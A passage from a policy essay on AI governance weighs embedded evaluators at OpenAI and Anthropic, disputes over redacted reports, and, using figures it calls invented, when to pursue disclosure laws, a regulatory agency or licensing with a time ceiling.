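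Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praised the choice of assessors but concluded that the terms fell short of Altman's pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the terms much more restrictive than the "employee level" access he had promised. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo was reporting by 4 December that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite answer.

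METR's first report from inside Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how much the terms matter. It examined how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers. Readers must therefore take much of the reasoning on trust.

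The companies keep control over the evidence and can end the arrangement, which reassures them but gives the public much weaker assurance. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that METR has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke, and that the social ties between METR's staff and AI companies, which METR discloses, would disqualify an ordinary auditor. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the officials who supervise banks from inside, but Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replied that those officials are effective only because serious government penalties back them.

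Here the commitment problem is reversed. The company keeps the power, so the company is the one that can't make its promise believable. Anthropic may fully intend to keep the evaluators whatever they find, but, as with the ruler's honest courts, an outsider can't tell that promise from one that would last only until the first damaging report.

Even so, outsiders have already acted on what the evaluators disclosed. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted its evidence. Liam Byrne, the chair of a British parliamentary committee, then asked the company for the full report, and it declined. Byrne (2026) wrote again on 4 December, asking for a confidential copy. Neither METR nor the committee has gained the power to make Anthropic share the report, but Byrne would not have known what to ask for without METR's disclosure. A company worried about a slippery slope could see this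 as the first step.

A modest law could make the arrangement more credible without giving anyone the power to write further rules. It could set a minimum level of access, forbid a company to dismiss evaluators during an assessment, and let an independent person settle disputes over redactions. It might also require that an unredacted copy go to a government office required to keep it secret. The legislature would have many details to decide. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for evaluators' access or reporting and no settled way to fund evaluators. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years.

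Writing those standards is somewhat urgent because, if voluntary arrangements do serve as prototypes for regulation, the companies are creating the prototype now. Amodei's November essay lists embedded evaluators among five principles for future legislation, and a legislature in a hurry might copy the terms already in use.

### If the companies grow stronger in the meantime

The seven-year ceiling assumes that licensing will be as easy to pass in the eighth year as in the first. That may be wrong, because AI companies are gaining money and influence as their products improve. In his June essay, Amodei cited the East India Company and the American monopolies of the late nineteenth century as companies that captured the state or took on some of its functions. He worried that AI would soon be too capable to entrust safely to either companies or governments alone.

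Suppose that the yearly chance of licensing starts at 20 per cent and shrinks by a quarter each year as the companies grow stronger (invented figures again). If the law with an agency took effect without a ceiling, licensing would have a 57 per cent chance of ever passing. With a seven-year ceiling, the chance would be only 10 per cent, so a ceiling meant to postpone licensing would mostly prevent it.

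But a developer that expects to grow stronger also has less reason to fear the agency. If it believes the same figures, a one-year ceiling is enough to make the law worth about 6.2, and licensing still has a 47 per cent chance of passing. So a company that insists on seven years either doesn't expect its influence to grow or is asking for more than it needs. Advocates can't tell which is true, but what the company tells its investors about its future might help them judge.

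The companies' power changes over time, and so does public alarm, which rises as AI becomes more capable and rose quickly in 2026. If alarm grows faster than lobbying, licensing will be more likely when the ceiling ends, and a patient advocate loses less by agreeing to a ceiling. However, a mistaken guess that the companies will stay weak may be impossible to correct later, whereas a legislature that acted too early could still relax the rules, at least if the companies remained as influential as they are today.

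### Where to begin

People who want stronger safeguards disagree about the order for reasons that the example makes fairly precise.

Some people, including Amodei in January, favour starting with a modest law. This suits someone who thinks that opponents can block a strong bill, that the danger is some way off, and that evidence will make the next step easier. The risk is that no further law may follow. In the example, 36 per cent of cases that start with a disclosure law and no agency still have no licensing after 20 years.

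Others would start with the power-shifting provision while it can still pass. An agency with little to do at first can hire experts and learn how the companies work, and it will already exist when the evidence changes. Karpf's objection to letting the industry police itself, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), points towards this sequence, though he doesn't set it out. He noted that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public while its chief executive called for restraint.

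Suppose that a failed attempt to force through an agency with no ceiling leaves no law at all. The best version that the developer would accept has a 49 per cent chance of leading to licensing within ten years, and the agency has an 89 per cent chance. For an advocate who wants licensing within ten years, the attempt is worth making if the agency has at least a 55 per cent chance of passing over the developer's opposition. For one concerned with the next five years, the threshold drops to 34 per cent, because the modest version does so little in that time. An advocate who expects danger soon should therefore accept a lower chance of passing the agency.

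Still others would offer no guarantees. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act, which sets minimum rules but no maximum, come close to this. A guarantee won't win over an opponent who objects to a safeguard's cost, and California's legislature made most of its concessions because of cost. A guarantee is also unnecessary if opponents expect strict rules anyway. And some advocates think it is wrong to bargain away protections that the public may need, whatever the companies would give in return.

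This last group has a good case against offering a ceiling at the start, but a weaker one against offering it in exchange for something. A sponsor could privately ask a company whether it would publicly support the bill if licensing were ruled out for a fixed number of years. A company that fears a slippery slope should be willing to agree. One that keeps raising new objections probably dislikes the duties themselves, and the sponsor can then withdraw the offer and work on reducing costs or finding votes elsewhere.
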